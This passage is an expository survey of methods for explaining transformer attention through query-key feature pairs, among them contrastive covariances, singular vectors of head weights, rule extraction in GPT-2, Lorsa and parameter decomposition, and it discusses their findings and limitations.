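In another test, researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow or, separately, whether it is red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group did so when they clashed. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". Averaging the two groups into one map could show a link between colour and fruit in both cases and hide whether they fit together, which decides the answer.

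Feature pairs can also show an influence that an attention map leaves out, like the influence of "opposite" in the sparse GPT-2. When Haiku completes a French sentence about the opposite of "petit", an "opposite" feature appears on the query side of the relevant heads. Weakening this feature made the model predict synonyms of "petit".

The expansion explains attention scores, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores too, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

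### Choosing the feature first

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without a dictionary. They decide in advance which feature to look for, then find the directions that carry it:

1. For each query q, take a key k⁺ that matches it in the chosen feature and a key k⁻ that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
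2. Average the tables qk⁺ᵀ and qk⁻ᵀ over many examples and subtract the second average from the first. Whatever the two cases share cancels.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition, which breaks the difference into pairs of one query direction and one key direction. The number of pairs needed for 99% of its squared size is the rank of the feature.

On artificial data with two known features, the method recovered the right ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. With fewer dimensions, the head stored the features in overlapping directions (superposition), and the method no longer separated them.

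In Llama 3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues studied heads that pick out the items of one category from a list. They needed one pair of directions for each of five categories, such as fruits and animals. Swapping the key components along these directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one category to another, so the heads must also use other features.

In a second task, the model is given a list of nine objects and the boxes they are in, and must name the box with the jam. Some heads find the box partly by order (the second object goes with the second box) and partly by the identity of the object. The order component had two or three pairs of directions, and the identity component had nine or ten. Swapping both components moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping random directions had almost no effect.

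Lee and colleagues could then split each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In their example the remainder was visible, and the order part gave some support to a wrong box, an error that is easy to miss in the final weights. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever feature one removes first. The larger limitation is that someone has to think of the feature beforehand, which is a problem for discovering unknown dependencies.

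### Are the features already in the weights?

The same decomposition can be applied directly to a head's score matrix W. It gives

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (y_iᵀu_k)(v_kᵀy_j),

where u_k and v_k are the singular vectors and σ_k are the singular values. Each query direction now has exactly one partner, so a head with 64-component queries and keys has at most 64 terms. But every matrix has such a decomposition, and its directions need not mean anything.

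Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, give a reason to expect that singular vectors often line up with features. They consider a head that learns to give a high score exactly when feature x is in the query and feature y is in the key. They prove that training leaves W with a single pair of singular vectors, which point along x and y if the features are spread evenly over all directions. In a small trained model with 100 features and 20 such pairs, the singular vectors lined up with all 20 pairs.

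Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether singular vectors match features, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. If they do match, and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the attention. The team measured relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) had used the same measure. In Pythia-160M heads that help identify which of two named people receives something, one to four terms were typically enough to reach the relative attention.

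The sparsity comes from how the weights line up with the vectors they multiply, not from the weights' low rank. A matrix with only a few large singular values could also produce only a few large terms, so Franco and colleagues rotated the singular vectors at random while leaving the singular values, and therefore the rank, unchanged. The sparsity disappeared. In some heads, the largest terms came from among the smallest singular values. A small head dimension limits how many terms there can be, but doesn't make most of them small.

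The count of one to four is probably too low, because terms can be negative. If the terms are 3, 2, −2 and −1, the total is 2, and the first term alone exceeds it, though the others are not negligible. The rotation test used a different measure of sparsity that avoids this problem. Some heads were much less sparse than others. Franco and colleagues did not examine what the directions in the language models stand for.

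### From feature pairs to rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) translated feature pairs in GPT-2 into rules about text. In one kind of rule, the head promotes "English" if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current token is "speaks". This requires a high coefficient between the two features and a value vector that favours "English".

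Other rules arise from competition in the softmax. Suppose "speaks" attends more to "Montreal" than to "Vancouver", but the value vector for "Montreal" doesn't favour "English". When both cities appear, "Montreal" reduces the weight on "Vancouver", so the head promotes "English" less. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. In a real example, a feature for the ends of web addresses weakens when "twitter" is in the text. On an attention map, "twitter" would have a large weight and appear to contribute to the feature it suppresses.

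They tested such effects in the first layer by adding one to four copies of the distracting word to a text. The more copies they added, the weaker the output feature became. Some heads also produce an effect that depends on how many times a word appears. For example, one first-layer feature grows stronger as the word "games" recurs.

About 100 rules of the simple, promoting kind described most output features well. The fit was worse in higher layers, which also needed more rules. The test was fairly easy, because the rules only had to separate texts in which a feature was strongest from texts in which it was absent, with no borderline cases.

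### One relation, several heads

Each method so far has taken a head as given, but a relation between two features may be spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, a report of preliminary work at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to imitate attention in an 18-layer transformer. Each feature had its own mixture of heads to carry it between positions. When they restricted every feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

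They also found signs of relations spread over layers. A single dictionary for the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. Residual connections may explain part of this reduction, since they carry the same features past both layers even if no relation is split between the layers.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces whole attention layers with a design called Lorsa. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 small ones, trained together to match the original layer's output. Each small head writes along only one direction, and only 64 are active at any position.

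About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to several original heads. One of these performs induction for the word "you". After "thank", for instance, it finds an earlier "you" that followed "thank". Two original heads in layer 5 contribute almost equally to this, so the attention map of either one shows only part of the relation.

Conversely, several relations can look like one. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three small heads attend from the equals sign to 36. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4 to 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. An attention map would show the same link three times, although each head carries different information.

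Lorsa does not fully separate the reasons for attending. Groups of its small heads share query and key weights, and making the queries and keys smaller made Lorsa clearly worse at imitating the original attention layer. Automated ratings of the heads' interpretability also fell in deeper layers, as they did for sparse autoencoders. The same researchers have since combined Lorsa with a similar replacement for feed-forward networks, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, can draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

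Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weight matrices into simple components that can span all the heads in a layer. In the second layer of the four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they used, no query or key component was confined to one head. One head looked like a typical previous-token head, but one query component and one key component together produced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query component sharply reduced that attention wherever it had been strong. The head that looked like a previous-token head also attended to punctuation, through a different key component.

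### Too many pairs, and more than one dictionary

The number of possible feature pairs grows with the square of the dictionary's size. With 25,000 features, each head has 625 million coefficients. A single attention score is easier to break down because few features are active at once. If 50 are active at each position, the score has 2,500 terms. But describing a head in general requires discarding most pairs before looking at them. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues kept 100 key features and, for each of those, 100 query features, which makes 10,000 pairs. Training models to attend sparsely, as Draye and colleagues did, at least leaves fewer links to explain.

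Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid a quadratic number of feature pairs by matching each query feature with only one key feature. With a single direction on each side of a pair, they could not reproduce the attention patterns faithfully using a reasonable number of active features. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of what they did reproduce, however many other features they added. They suspect that such simple pairs may be unable to reproduce the patterns faithfully.

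This seems at odds with Franco and colleagues' one to four terms, but they explained selected heads on one kind of sentence, while Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce attention patterns across varied text. Lee and colleagues needed nine or ten directions for an object's identity, which also suggests that some relations don't reduce to one direction on each side.

The pairs also depend on the dictionary. A larger one may divide "name" into "name of an aunt" and "name of a city", turning one link into several. Bushnaq and colleagues found that in transcoders, which imitate feed-forward networks with sparse features, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. With their own method, they found 6,500 to 7,000 components even when they varied its capacity eightfold. In the second layer, they found 15 query components and 48 key components, or 720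 pairs, few enough for a person to go through.

Different dictionaries may sometimes agree. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are really neurons of the original network. But even a stable dictionary leaves a remainder, r. If r is large, the terms that contain it can be large too, and they have no label.

### From learned features back to inputs

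A link between learned features can show why a head attended without showing which inputs were responsible. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The heads that choose the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature at the option 1945, and moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer. The feature seems to combine the date with information from the question. The researchers could not trace the feature further back because the unexplained remainder obscured its sources at other positions.

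One pair of learned features can represent a relation among many inputs. If the query feature depends on two tokens and the key feature on three others, their product depends on all five. Friedman and colleagues point out that one can replace the features directly with tokens only in the first layer. In later layers, the rules become chains of earlier rules, and feed-forward networks make even those chains incomplete.

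A pair of components can also interact strongly without reflecting a real relation in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query component for verbs such as "is" that interacts with a key component for "it". This helps the model recognise phrases like "it is", but the attention head also links "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

One could turn feature pairs into a map of inputs by changing one input at a time and recomputing each pair's contribution to the attention score. In the multiple-choice case, changing a word of the question would show whether the "correct answer" term depends on that word. This would take as many runs as an ordinary perturbation map, but it would also show which part of the score had changed.
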